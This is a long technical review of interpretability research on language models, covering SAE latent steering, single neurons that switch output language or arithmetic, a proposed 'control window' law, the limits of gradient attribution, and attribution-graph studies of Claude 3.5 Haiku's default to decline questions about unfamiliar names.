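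Llama-3.1-8B provided the clearest evidence of causation. Its SAE was trained on the chat version of the model, while the other two models' SAEs were trained on versions without chat training. At a dose of +5 along its top-ranked latent, none of the practical answers contained the model's introspective vocabulary. At +10, between 50% and 80% did, depending on the prompt, and 83.3% of those answers stayed intact. This is a sharp onset in coherent text, but two doses are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep curve here either.

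### Telling a switch from a breakdown

Two other latents in Qwen3-1.7B show patterns that a researcher might confuse with a mode switch. For a latent labelled as humans creating art, the share of answers with philosophical vocabulary rose from 0% at −1000 to 50% without steering and 98.6% at +500, then fell slightly to 91.7% at +1000, which is a graded response. For a latent labelled as metaphysical questions, the share rose to 51.4% at +500 and fell to 1.4% at +1000, but 88.9% of the answers at +1000 were loops or jumbled words, so the drop reflects broken output rather than a change of mode.

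The researchers turned the distinction into a rule and fixed it before running a larger screen. A latent counts as a mode-switch candidate if, at some dose,

- the vocabulary typical of its normal texts appears at least 30 percentage points less often than at its peak,
- fewer than 10% of the answers are broken, and
- the text's average surprisal under the unsteered model is less than twice the normal level.

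They applied the rule to the 50 top-ranked latents in Qwen3-1.7B, using five doses and 12,000 answers. The rule classed 38 latents as graded or flat, 11 as breakdowns, and one as a candidate switch. But every answer at the candidate's positive doses was a string of repeated words separated by commas. The program that looked for broken text missed this because it checked only for very short answers, long runs of one character, and a word repeated six times in a row.

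The surprisal condition favoured the kind of broken text it was meant to exclude. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the broken candidate scored only 1.3 times the normal surprisal and passed. The shift to a contemplative voice was unexpected, so it scored 6.8 times the normal level and failed. A second screen used a general measure of how far the vocabulary had shifted, and automated reviewers judged all ten of its strongest cases to be degenerate text.

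The screen found no further clean switch, but it can't show that switches are rare. In Qwen3-1.7B, the text became repetitive before doses were large enough to change the model's way of speaking, so the screen had little chance of finding a clean switch. The researchers did not repeat the screen on Gemma or Llama, whose text stayed coherent at doses that changed their behaviour, and they give no estimate of how common mode switches are.

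### Steering several latents together

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also subtracted three latents at once from Qwen3-1.7B. The latents were labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers and wonder at the cosmos, and their directions were nearly perpendicular. At a dose of −500, subtracting any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact. Subtracting all three sometimes kept a recipe's layout but filled it with meaningless codes such as "Vc. 100+". A strict automatic check found these codes in 7 of 72 answers.

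Part of the difference is size. The three directions add up to a vector of length 1.91, so the joint dose was really a push of about 955. The researchers therefore compared it with other pushes that distorted the activation by a similar amount:

| What they steered in Qwen3-1.7B | Answers with placeholders |
|---|---|
| The three latents together, −500 | 7 of 72 |
| The philosophy-of-mind latent alone, −1000 | 1 of 90 |
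| 50 random directions, −1000 | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three latents, −500 | 0 of 360 |

The random directions and the other sets of three damaged the text in other ways, and one set broke over half of the answers. But they never, or only very rarely, emptied out a recipe while keeping its layout, so this failure depends on which directions the researchers removed as well as on the size of the push. In Gemma 2 2B, adding three latents broke 58.3% of the practical answers, compared with 1.7% for random pushes of the same size.

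The evidence that the three latents have a joint role is weaker. The confidence intervals for the first two rows of the table overlap slightly. In Llama, removing three latents broke 20.8% of practical answers, and removing one with a push of matching size broke 12.5%. With 24 answers in each group, that difference is too small to be meaningful. The labels were also a poor guide to the latents' effects. Directions that seemed to concern how a model talks about itself also affected how it wrote a soup recipe, so they fail the test of selectivity at these doses.

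### Splitting, absorption and the choice of dictionary

A single property can also be spread over several latents. Feature splitting occurs when one latent in a small SAE corresponds to two or more in a larger one. *A is for Absorption* (2024) measured this by training classifiers to recognise a word's first letter from the best k latents. A jump in accuracy when k goes from 1 to 2 shows that one latent was not enough to identify the letter. Accuracy jumped in this way for L but not for N, and splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

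A related problem, absorption, follows from the loss. Suppose one latent represents words that start with L and another represents the word "lion". On the token "lion" both are active, which adds 2λ to the loss. If the SAE adds the L direction to the lion latent's direction, it can reconstruct the activation equally well with only the lion latent active, which lowers the loss by λ. The L latent then stays at zero on "lion", even though the language model still represents the first letter. *A is for Absorption* found more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

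Absorption matters for switches because a latent can be inactive even when the property it tracks is present. A disclaimer latent could be at zero in the middle of a disclaimer if a more specific latent had activated instead. Ablating the disclaimer latent would then leave some disclaimers in place, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has a backup mechanism. Smith and colleagues note that a newer design, the Matryoshka SAE, seems to have reduced absorption substantially by changing the loss, so the problem may be fixable.

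The objection that there's no unique dictionary is harder to answer. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen cite a 2025 paper by Leask and colleagues, which showed that SAEs of different widths don't converge on one set of basic features. Jørgensen and Hansen cite work by Paulo and Belrose (2026) in which SAEs trained on the same data learned different features. The number of latents therefore depends partly on the SAE, so counting them can't establish how many settings the language model has.

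An SAE can reconstruct its input well even when most of its learned features are wrong. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of the four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of those features, while accounting for about 71% of the variance in the data. Real activations may be easier or harder to decompose.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who commented on the DeepMind report, accepts much of this criticism. He describes SAEs as a form of clustering with loose links to the model's mechanisms, but argues that even rough tools should be useful. This position is reasonable for someone looking for a switch, because a latent can supply a candidate direction and a steering experiment can show that the direction has an effect, whether or not another SAE would have found it. The claim that the model itself uses the latent as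 a switch needs further evidence.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

Even if latents are only candidate switches, they should be good candidates. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and producing 500 concepts in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The detection score is the probability that a method rates a text with the concept above one without it, so 0.5 is chance. For steering, a language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a low rating on any one of them lowers it sharply.

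| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

SAE latents did worse than the difference in means on both tasks, and every method in the table that adds a direction did far worse than prompting. Choosing latents with labelled examples almost closed the gap in detection but didn't improve steering. The linear probe shows the same difference between detecting a property and changing it, since it was among the best detectors and the worst at steering.

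Wu and colleagues attribute part of the SAEs' poor results to the labels. The automatic labels tended to describe individual words and miss broader concepts, so a latent could fail because its label was wrong. Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation in 2026. They labelled latents in Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball", and kept the 50 best matches from each forum. They also set the steering strength separately for each latent. On several forums, steering with these latents scored about as well as the LoRA result from *AxBench*, though still below prompting.

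This is only a partial rebuttal, because prompting also did better with the new labels, which suggests that some of the concepts were easier. Selecting the best matches shows that some latents steer well, but a researcher who starts with a particular behaviour needs a latent for it, and there may not be one. Sparser SAEs were not noticeably better for steering, although Wang and colleagues had reported in 2025 that the link between interpretability and useful steering was clearest in sparse ones. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with latents as "controlled damage" to the model.

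In a harder test of detection, the DeepMind team trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on new datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) that were absent from training. An ordinary linear probe was almost perfect on the new data, while the best single SAE latent did worse. Classifiers that used several latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but transferred less well. The team had expected the SAE to do well, because a classifier with only a few interpretable latents should have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations improved the results but did not close the gap with the linear probe.

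Smith and colleagues lowered the priority of basic SAE research, citing these results and negative ones from other groups. For instance, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that adding SAE-based classifiers to sets of simpler ones brought no consistent improvement. They report in *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* that promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong baseline.

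Goodfire, a company that develops SAE-based tools, objects that such comparisons mostly use clean labels and data similar to the training set, which favours ordinary probes. The DeepMind test is less open to this criticism because it used new jailbreaks and datasets, though it had plenty of labelled examples. Marks objects that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe at classification, so losing to one is little evidence about whether the latents are correct. Another commenter suggested that a model may use its own concept, close but not identical to harmful intent, and that a latent could capture this concept accurately while scoring worse on human labels.

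These replies weaken the case that SAEs have failed to find what the model represents, but they don't supply a latent for harmful intent. The DeepMind team did find the latents useful for checking their data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well without detecting harm.

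## Single neurons that change a behaviour

Neurons are part of the language model itself, so everyone who studies a model works with the same ones, whereas the latents of a sparse autoencoder depend on how someone trained it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, reported an early example of a neuron that controls a behaviour. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that carries one running state through the text, on 82 million Amazon product reviews. One of its 4,096 units tracked sentiment. A threshold on this unit alone sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used every unit. Holding the unit at +1 made the network write favourable reviews, and holding it at −1 made it write unfavourable ones, although some of these included praise.

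The unit's final values on the film reviews formed two separate peaks, as a two-position switch might produce, but the peaks may only reflect the data, since the reviews were either positive or negative. The generated samples came from the two extreme settings, so they don't show what happens in between.

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for such neurons in transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. One neuron was active on French text, and also on French names in other text. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, setting a French neuron to zero raised the average surprisal on French text by 8% and left other text almost unaffected. In the largest, which has about 524,000, removing one neuron raised surprisal on French by only 0.2%. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues,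 2023) shows that a similar German neuron works as part of a larger circuit, in which later neurons that complete common German sequences become active only if the German neuron is active.

Improving a model's predictions of French text is different from making it write in French. Two later papers controlled the output language, but by changing whole groups of neurons. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) added to the activations of neurons specific to the target language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) set the target language's neurons to their average values on text in that language, and also suppressed the neurons for the original language. Liu made Qwen3-4B answer in Chinese with only one neuron, but he had to activate it much more strongly than the model does.

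### How one neuron writes to the residual stream

In a slightly simplified version of the formula that Gurnee and colleagues give, a feed-forward layer with n neurons turns the residual stream h into

h′ = h + a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ, where aᵢ = σ(wᵢ·γ(h) + bᵢ)

The function γ rescales the stream to a standard length, the weights wᵢ and bᵢ determine what neuron i responds to, σ brings negative values close to zero, and vᵢ is the neuron's fixed vector. Qwen3-4B has 9,728 neurons in each layer, which compute aᵢ with a somewhat different formula but write to the stream in the same way.

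A neuron can therefore only move the stream forwards or backwards along its own vector. In models such as Qwen and Llama, a researcher who fixes the neuron's activation by hand has the same kind of effect as one who adds a multiple of v directly:

r becomes r + t·v

where r is the residual stream at that layer and t is the dose. Single-neuron control is a special case of steering, in which the model's own weights supply the direction.

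A dose that is tiny for one neuron can be overwhelming for another, because neurons' vectors differ in length and the residual stream grows from layer to layer. An experiment at one fixed dose may miss a neuron that works at a different dose. Liu therefore measures the dose relative to the size of the stream.

### The control window

Later components rescale the stream before they read it, so they respond to its direction rather than its length. Liu therefore describes the effect of a push by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the changed stream, r + t·v, and the neuron's vector, v. Alignment is 0 when the two are perpendicular and 1 when they point the same way.

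Before the push, r and v are usually almost perpendicular. They then form the two short sides of a right triangle, and by Pythagoras' theorem the changed stream has length

|r + t·v| = √(|r|² + t²|v|²)

Its extent along v is t|v|, and dividing this by the total length gives the alignment. If B = |r|/|v| is the dose at which the push is as long as the stream itself, and g = t/B is the relative dose, the result simplifies to

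alignment = g/√(1 + g²)

Liu calls B the coherence budget. Suppose the stream has length 100 and the neuron's vector has length 2, so B is 100/2 = 50. A dose of 50 gives g = 1 and turns the stream by 45 degrees, so its alignment with the neuron's vector is 0.71. A dose of 500 gives g = 10 and an alignment of 0.995, so later layers receive little besides the neuron's vector.

Measurements in six models matched the formula to two decimal places. This confirms that the vectors start out nearly perpendicular, since the rest of the formula follows from geometry. The claim that only direction matters is less exact. The stream's length doesn't affect the next component, but later layers add their vectors to a stream that is now longer, so they change its direction less.

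As the dose rises, the behaviour may flip at some alignment, and at some alignment the text collapses into repetition or jumbled words. Liu's control-window law states that coherent control exists if and only if

alignment at the flip < alignment at collapse

He concedes that this is close to a definition, since coherent control means that the behaviour has changed while the text is still intact. The inequality becomes an empirical claim only if researchers can predict both thresholds before they intervene.

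To estimate the collapse threshold, he took 24 random neurons in each model and raised the dose until the text became repetitive. The relative dose at which this happened is the collapse coefficient, and the alignment formula turns it into a ceiling. These are the averages for five of the eight models:

| Model | Collapse coefficient | Ceiling on alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1.79 | 0.87 |
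| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.46 | 0.83 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.38 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.37 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.31 | 0.30 |

A behaviour that flips at an alignment of 0.30 needs a relative dose g of 0.30/√(1 − 0.30²), or about 0.31. In Llama, the text stays readable up to a relative dose of 1.46, so the window is open. With a budget of 50, any dose between about 16 and 73 should change the behaviour and leave the text readable. In Gemma-3, the text collapses at a relative dose of about 0.31, just before the behaviour would flip, so the window is closed. The margin is thin, with the collapse at an alignment of 0.296 and the flip at 0.300. A behaviour that flipped at 0.25 would have an open window in Gemma-3.

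A second obstacle in Gemma-3 is that it rescales each feed-forward layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which limits how much one neuron can contribute. In the four Gemma neurons that Liu checked, no activation up to ±80 raised the alignment above 0.19. Adding the vector directly to the stream avoids this limit, but the text then collapses at the low ceiling.

He attributes the low ceiling to Gemma's residual stream, whose length lies almost entirely along one dimension. A modest push might then swamp the smaller components that carry most of the information. The evidence is thin. Across eight models, the collapse coefficient tended to rise with the number of dimensions that share the stream's length, but the correlation was not statistically significant. Phi's stream is also fairly concentrated, with about five effective dimensions, yet its ceiling is normal.

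### A neuron for Chinese

Subtracting the vector of neuron 347 in layer 25 switched Qwen3-4B to Chinese on all 12 prompts, while adding it did not produce Chinese. The neuron's measured flip point is 0.32 and its ceiling is 0.84, so the window is wide. Asked "What is a computer?", the model explained in fluent Chinese that a computer is an electronic device for performing tasks. Liu ran the same test on ten random neurons in that layer, with doses matched to their budgets, and none of them changed the language.

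The flip point depends on how many tokens the model generates before the answer's language is checked. At alignments of 0.28 to 0.70, half or more of the answers were in Chinese from the first token. At 0.20 it took 96 tokens to reach that level, and below about 0.18 the switch did not happen. A single flip point therefore applies only to a particular answer length, and the choice of length can determine whether a narrow window counts as open. With a ceiling of 0.25, for example, this neuron's window would be closed for the first token and open for an answer of 100 tokens.

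These experiments don't show that the model normally uses this neuron to choose a language. An alignment of 0.32 requires a relative dose of 0.34, so the neuron has to write a vector about a third as long as the entire residual stream. On ordinary text, most of the neurons that Liu selected have an alignment close to zero. Recording neuron 347 while the model answers Chinese prompts without intervention would test whether it normally plays a role. If its alignment stayed near zero, an experimenter could still force the mode through this neuron, but something else would normally set it.

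Earlier ablations suggest that the mechanism is distributed. Liu, Li and Wu removed 200 neurons associated with language from Qwen3-4B, and no Chinese appeared in its English answers. The 50 neurons that their method ranked highest were all in the last four layers, so the experiment did not directly test neuron 347. Liu, Li and Wu concluded that attention spreads the choice of language over many components and that the feed-forward neurons mostly respond to that choice.

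The two papers' results also differ on how late in the network an intervention can work. When Liu, Li and Wu added a language direction to the residual stream of Qwen3-4B, it changed the language at layers 9 to 22 but had no effect from layer 24 onwards. They described the later layers as already committed to a language. Yet neuron 347 writes in layer 25. One possible explanation is that the layer comparison used the same strength at every layer, so the added direction became weaker relative to the stream as the stream grew. Another is that the neuron's vector differs from the language direction in a way that the last layers amplify. A comparison at equal relative strengths would help to separate these explanations.

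After the push stopped, the answers stayed in Chinese in 83% to 100% of cases. Liu traced this to the text already written. When given the opening of a Chinese answer, the unmodified model continued in Chinese on 11 of 12 prompts. It never switched to Chinese from its normal English openings.

### A neuron for multiplication

Arithmetic is easier to score than language because each answer can be checked against the product. Neuron 13312 in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B turns addition into multiplication. Given "3+4=", the model writes "3×4=12". The change begins at an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4. The ceiling is about 0.84, but the output starts to deteriorate around 0.75. A neuron in Qwen3.5-2B has almost the same effect and switches the operation at 0.31. Examples of addition in the prompt did not prevent the switch in Llama.

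The model gets the products right, so the push appears to change which operation it carries out without damaging its ability to calculate. This is a good but narrow sign that the push is selective, and Liu does not claim that the model's other abilities survive.

The switch never appeared in the first six tokens at any of thirteen doses, and first appeared at the eighth token. He interprets this as the minimum time the behaviour needs to develop. The delay could also have a simpler cause. A test for the product can't succeed until the model has written it, and in a string such as "3+4=12" the answer comes at about the eighth token.

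Another experiment gives better evidence that the generated text contributes to the switch. Liu compared the probabilities the model gave to two complete answers, one with the product and one with the sum. Without a push, the product's log-probability was 3.5 lower than the sum's. The push narrowed the gap to about 0.4 at best, so the sum remained the likelier answer at every dose. When the model wrote freely, however, it switched to the product at an alignment of about 0.30. Rewriting the plus sign as a multiplication sign may complete the switch, since 12 is then the correct continuation. The comparison is imperfect because products tend to be longer than sums, and longer strings have lower probabilities.

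When the push ends, most answers return to addition, and only 8% to 33% still give the product. The arithmetic neuron therefore fails the persistence test even more clearly than the language neuron.

### Behaviours without such a neuron

Liu reports other neurons that impose a fixed template on the answer. One in Qwen3.5-2B, with a flip point near 0.6, makes the model declare every simple sum "mathematically impossible". This neuron also has an open window, but it blocks an ability rather than redirecting it, so an open window does not guarantee selectivity.

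For other behaviours he found no such neuron. He looked for one that would make Llama answer in JSON, a structured data format, instead of prose. He intervened on 1,200 neurons in eight layers and found none that did. He then scored all 57,344 neurons in four layers by how much they raised the probability of an opening brace, and tested the top 24 in each layer. Many produced the brace, but none produced valid JSON on more than a quarter of the prompts. When he asked for JSON in the prompt, the model wrote it correctly every time.

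A search for a neuron that reverses the order of a sorted list also failed. The best candidates gave descending order on only two of twelve lists, both of which already began with their largest number. Many unrelated neurons also produced descending order on those two lists, and pushing neurons on the other lists mostly scrambled the order. The searches found a controlling neuron for language and arithmetic but not for JSON or sorting. Larger searches might change that result, particularly if several neurons have to act together.

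### Why gradient attribution misses these neurons

Testing every neuron separately takes at least one run per neuron, and Qwen3-4B has about 350,000 of them. Gradient attribution is faster. It uses a single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, to compute the slope of a chosen output score with respect to every activation. Multiplying the slope by the size of a proposed change estimates that change's effect on the score. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) explains that this method treats the network as linear, so it ignores curvature.

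An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) shows how large the error can be. The function 1 − e^(−5x) rises by 0.993 as x goes from 0 to 1, so x accounts for nearly all of the output. But the curve has flattened by x = 1, where its slope is only 0.034. A method that uses only the slope at that point would give x almost no importance.

A neuron can present the opposite case, a curve that starts flat and becomes steep. Let M be the score for Chinese minus the score for English, and let c be the alignment. Near the starting point,

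M ≈ M₀ + αc + ½βc²

where α is the slope and β the curvature. If M₀ = −1, α = 0 and β = 24, the slope predicts that no push will have any effect. But at c = 0.3 the last term adds 1.08, which makes M positive and switches the language. Liu argues that controlling neurons are like this because their vectors point away from the direction that the output reads immediately, and later layers turn the push into a change of behaviour. The language neuron ranked in the bottom few percent by gradient. In a set of 61 neurons, the arithmetic neuron ranked last by gradient and first by curvature.

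Other research supports the point that slopes can miss important components. *AtP* (2024) found many such false negatives in attention, where a component's effect can level off and leave almost no slope. In GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* found that four components accounted for 80% of the error. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) corrected for curvature in the components most likely to need it. Correcting 19.0% of the components in Gemma-2-2B lowered the median error by 30.1%.

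The specific explanation is less well supported. When Liu refitted the language neuron's responses using only pushes with the effective sign, the score for the first token crossed zero at an alignment of about 0.25, close to the measured flip point. He attributes the improvement partly to a real first-order response that his earlier fit had averaged out. A slope of zero therefore can't fully explain the neuron's low rank. He also contradicts himself about the arithmetic neuron, describing it in one passage as writing directly along the output's reading direction and in another as off-axis.

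His second reason is that gradients favour neurons with long vectors, which have small budgets and collapse early. This matters for experiments that give every neuron the same absolute dose. It matters much less under his own account, because a small budget lowers both the dose needed for the flip and the dose that causes collapse, leaving the window between their alignments unchanged.

Curvature was also a poor search tool. Among 200 neurons in two Qwen models, those with the highest curvature had no effect on arithmetic. Liu instead finds candidates by running contrasting prompts, such as English and Chinese ones, and ranking neurons by how much their activations change between them. The earlier method of Liu, Li and Wu multiplied this change by how closely the neuron's vector aligns with the output's reading direction. That product is low for any neuron that works indirectly through later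 layers, which may be why the method tended to select neurons in the last four layers.

None of this rules out gradient methods in general. Liu's claim covers only slopes measured at one point for the next token, not methods that average the slope along the path of the change. Averaging would recover the full effect in both of the curves above. In a comparison on six models, Liu, Li and Wu found that their method beat gradients on Qwen3-4B but did worse on Llama.

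### Fifteen predictions

The evidence for the control window comes from a preprint with a single author, who works at the security company Palo Alto Networks and selected the neurons himself. In the most important test, he used his account to make predictions about 15 neurons in five models that he had not used to develop it, and fixed those predictions before intervening. All 15 neurons were associated with refusal, so the results may not apply to language or arithmetic.

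He predicted each ceiling from the model's weights, one run on ordinary text, and a collapse coefficient for the model's family. The average error was 0.14 for the 14 neurons with a numerical prediction (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), and about 0.07 for neurons in the first 80% of the layers.

A much simpler rule predicts his published figures equally well. Predicting 0.82 for every Qwen and Llama neuron and 0.30 for every Gemma neuron gives an average error of 0.137, compared with 0.139 for his predictions. Most of his success therefore comes from knowing that Gemma is fragile, and the calculations for individual neurons did not measurably improve the predictions. An error of this size in alignment can also mean a large error in dose, because alignment changes slowly at high doses. For example, exceeding a ceiling of 0.83 by 0.14 takes 2.7 times the dose.

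Liu also predicted whether each window would be open or closed, and was right about 11 of the 15. Ten were open, so guessing "open" every time would have scored 10, and guessing "open unless the model is Gemma" would have scored 12. He accepts that his result barely beats always guessing "open" and treats the ceiling error as the main finding.

Two of the four misses were neurons near the end of the network. He had predicted that their windows would be open, but they had no effect on the behaviour at any dose that left the text intact. Under a rule he set in advance, such cases count as a separate kind of closed window and not as violations of the law. This makes the law hard to refute, because a neuron predicted to have an open window can have no effect and still not count as a violation.

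Another neuron appeared to violate the inequality, because the text collapsed at 0.57 and the behaviour flipped only at 0.67. Liu traced the collapse to pushes with the wrong sign. When he measured again with the right sign, the behaviour flipped at about 0.40 and the text stayed intact up to at least 0.85. The correction is reasonable, but he made it after seeing the result.

The account has no comparable way to predict the flip point. For the held-out neurons, he assumed a value of 0.45 in all but one of the cases where he gave a number, but the nine flip points he measured ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. He also tried to calculate flip points from the curvature formula, but for several Llama neurons that flipped at 0.4 to 0.6 it gave alignments of 1.0 to 1.4, and an alignment cannot exceed 1. Responses to small doses did not help either, because random neurons in the same layers responded almost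 as strongly as the controlling ones. A researcher can therefore estimate roughly how hard to push a neuron before the text breaks, but has to run the experiment to learn whether the behaviour changes first.

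## Circuits that hold a default until something overrides it

A single direction, latent or neuron is the simplest candidate for a switch, but a mode can also depend on the connections between components. One component may keep a behaviour on by default until another inhibits it. Researchers have found a circuit of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that affects whether the model answers a factual question or replies that it can't.

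Suppose a component for declining to answer has the activation

a = max(0, 5 − 2k)

where 5 is an input it receives in every conversation and k measures how strongly the model recognises the name in the question. With an unknown name, k is 0, a is 5, and the model declines. Once k reaches 2.5, a is 0 and the model answers. Neither component is a switch by itself, because the outcome depends on the balance between them. That balance can also shift gradually: at k = 1.5, the declining component is still active, with a value of 2. The circuit looks like a two-position switch only if most names produce a k close to 0 or above 2.5.

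### Activation patching

Activation patching shows where in a network the information behind an answer sits. It needs two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different answers, such as a question about a famous song and the same question about an obscure one. The researcher then

1. runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations,
2. runs it on the second prompt, but replaces the activation at one layer and token with the saved one,
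3. measures how far the output moves towards the first prompt's answer, and
4. repeats this for other layers and tokens.

The usual measure is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers:

recovery = (patched gap − second prompt's gap) / (first prompt's gap − second prompt's gap)

If the gap is 4 on the first prompt, −1 on the second, and 3 after patching, the recovery is 4/5, or 0.8. A high value means the activation is enough to restore most of the difference between the two prompts' gaps. Patching in the opposite direction tests whether the activation is necessary. Unlike strong steering, patching inserts an activation that the model produced, although in a different context.

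In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used patching to trace how Gemma 2 2B and 9B recall facts. Recall depends mainly on attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each separately move information between tokens. Heads in early layers gather the parts of a name at its last token. Heads in later layers copy facts about the named person or thing from there to the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer.

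### Latents for known and unknown names

The last token of a name is therefore a good place to look for a sign that the model recognises the name. Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each SAE latent, they compared how often it was active on known and unknown names, and they picked the latents that separated the two groups best across all four subjects. One was active on known names of every kind, and another on unknown names, including "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men".

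Steering the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-name latent made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Steering with the known-name latent reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it led the model to invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

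The steering vectors had about twice the norm of the residual stream, so these results alone don't show that the model normally uses the latents. Ablation gives better evidence. Refusals fell sharply when the researchers altered the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name direction.

The SAEs came from the base model, which had not yet been through chat training and had not learned to decline such questions. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused an existing recognition mechanism. This mechanism also affects recall. The heads that copy facts normally attend more to known names, and steering with the unknown-name latent reduced that attention even for famous names. The same signal can therefore make the model more likely to decline and also reduce the information available for an answer.

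### How an attribution graph is built

Patching tests one location at a time and doesn't show how latents affect each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues developed attribution graphs to show these interactions (*Circuit Tracing*, 2025). Each graph maps the steps from a particular prompt to a particular output token.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to an SAE but predicts the outputs of the feed-forward layers from their inputs. Each latent takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million latents.

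Replacing the feed-forward layers with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement predicted the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts. The researchers therefore correct it for each prompt they study by adding error terms equal to the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the feed-forward layers. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale the residual stream. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

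With those parts frozen, the input to a latent t, before its threshold, is a simple sum:

hₜ = a₁w₁ₜ + a₂w₂ₜ + … + aₙwₙₜ

Here a is the strength of an earlier latent and w is the weight of its connection to t. A latent with a strength of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, and one with a negative weight inhibits t. The sum also includes inputs from the error terms and the prompt's tokens. Each term in the sum is one edge in the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so an algorithm removes the least influential parts of the graph. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth while reducing the behaviour explained by only 20%. Researchers then group latents with related meanings by hand.

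The resulting graph is a hypothesis, which researchers test by changing latents in the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph led from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When they suppressed the Texas latents and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

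### What the replacement model leaves out

Freezing attention hides why information moved from one token to another. Haiku chose option B, 1945, in a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph linked this answer to a latent active on tokens that follow "(b)", but did not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

The error terms have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't trace anything back through them. When Haiku refused a request for malware that was written in scrambled letters, error terms accounted for almost everything on the scrambled tokens, so researchers couldn't find where the refusal originated.

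Inactive latents are a particular problem for circuits with a default, because a graph shows only latents that are active on the prompt and so omits a default that something has suppressed. Ameisen and colleagues address this by comparing a prompt that leaves the default on with one that turns it off.

The replacement model may reach the right output by a different route from the original model. The researchers made the same changes in both models and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew with each layer. Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. According to Neuronpedia, a platform for interpretability tools, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have since worked together to replicate and extend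 the method.

### The "can't answer" default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. The name is unfamiliar to the model, and its reply was an apology that it could find no record of him. In the graph, latents related to sport pushed towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" latents had more influence. This group received direct input from latents that are active in any conversation between a user and the assistant, so "can't answer" seems to be the model's default. Latents for unfamiliar names strengthened this default, and they too appear to be active by default whenever a name comes up.

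This default is specific to the assistant role. When the researchers gave Haiku the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without the conversation format, it continued with "Pickleball".

The same question about Michael Jordan produced "Basketball". Latents for known names and known answers were active, and they inhibited the "can't answer" group. Interventions supported this account in both directions:

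- Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin question made the model name an apparently random sport, in one case chess.
- Inhibiting them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

The circuit can also misfire. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. Some of the known-name and known-answer latents were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Inhibiting them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name probably suppressed the default even though the model couldn't name any of his papers. Once it had begun to answer, it produced a plausible guess. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of the paper's authors, the default stayed on and the model replied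 that it didn't know.

Besides name recognition, a model may contain other signs that it is about to be wrong. In Gemma 2B, an earlier model, Ferrando and colleagues found a latent whose strength just before the answer helped to separate correct answers from errors. Given one correct answer and one error, the latent's strength would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, where chance is 50%. This signal is therefore informative but far from reliable.

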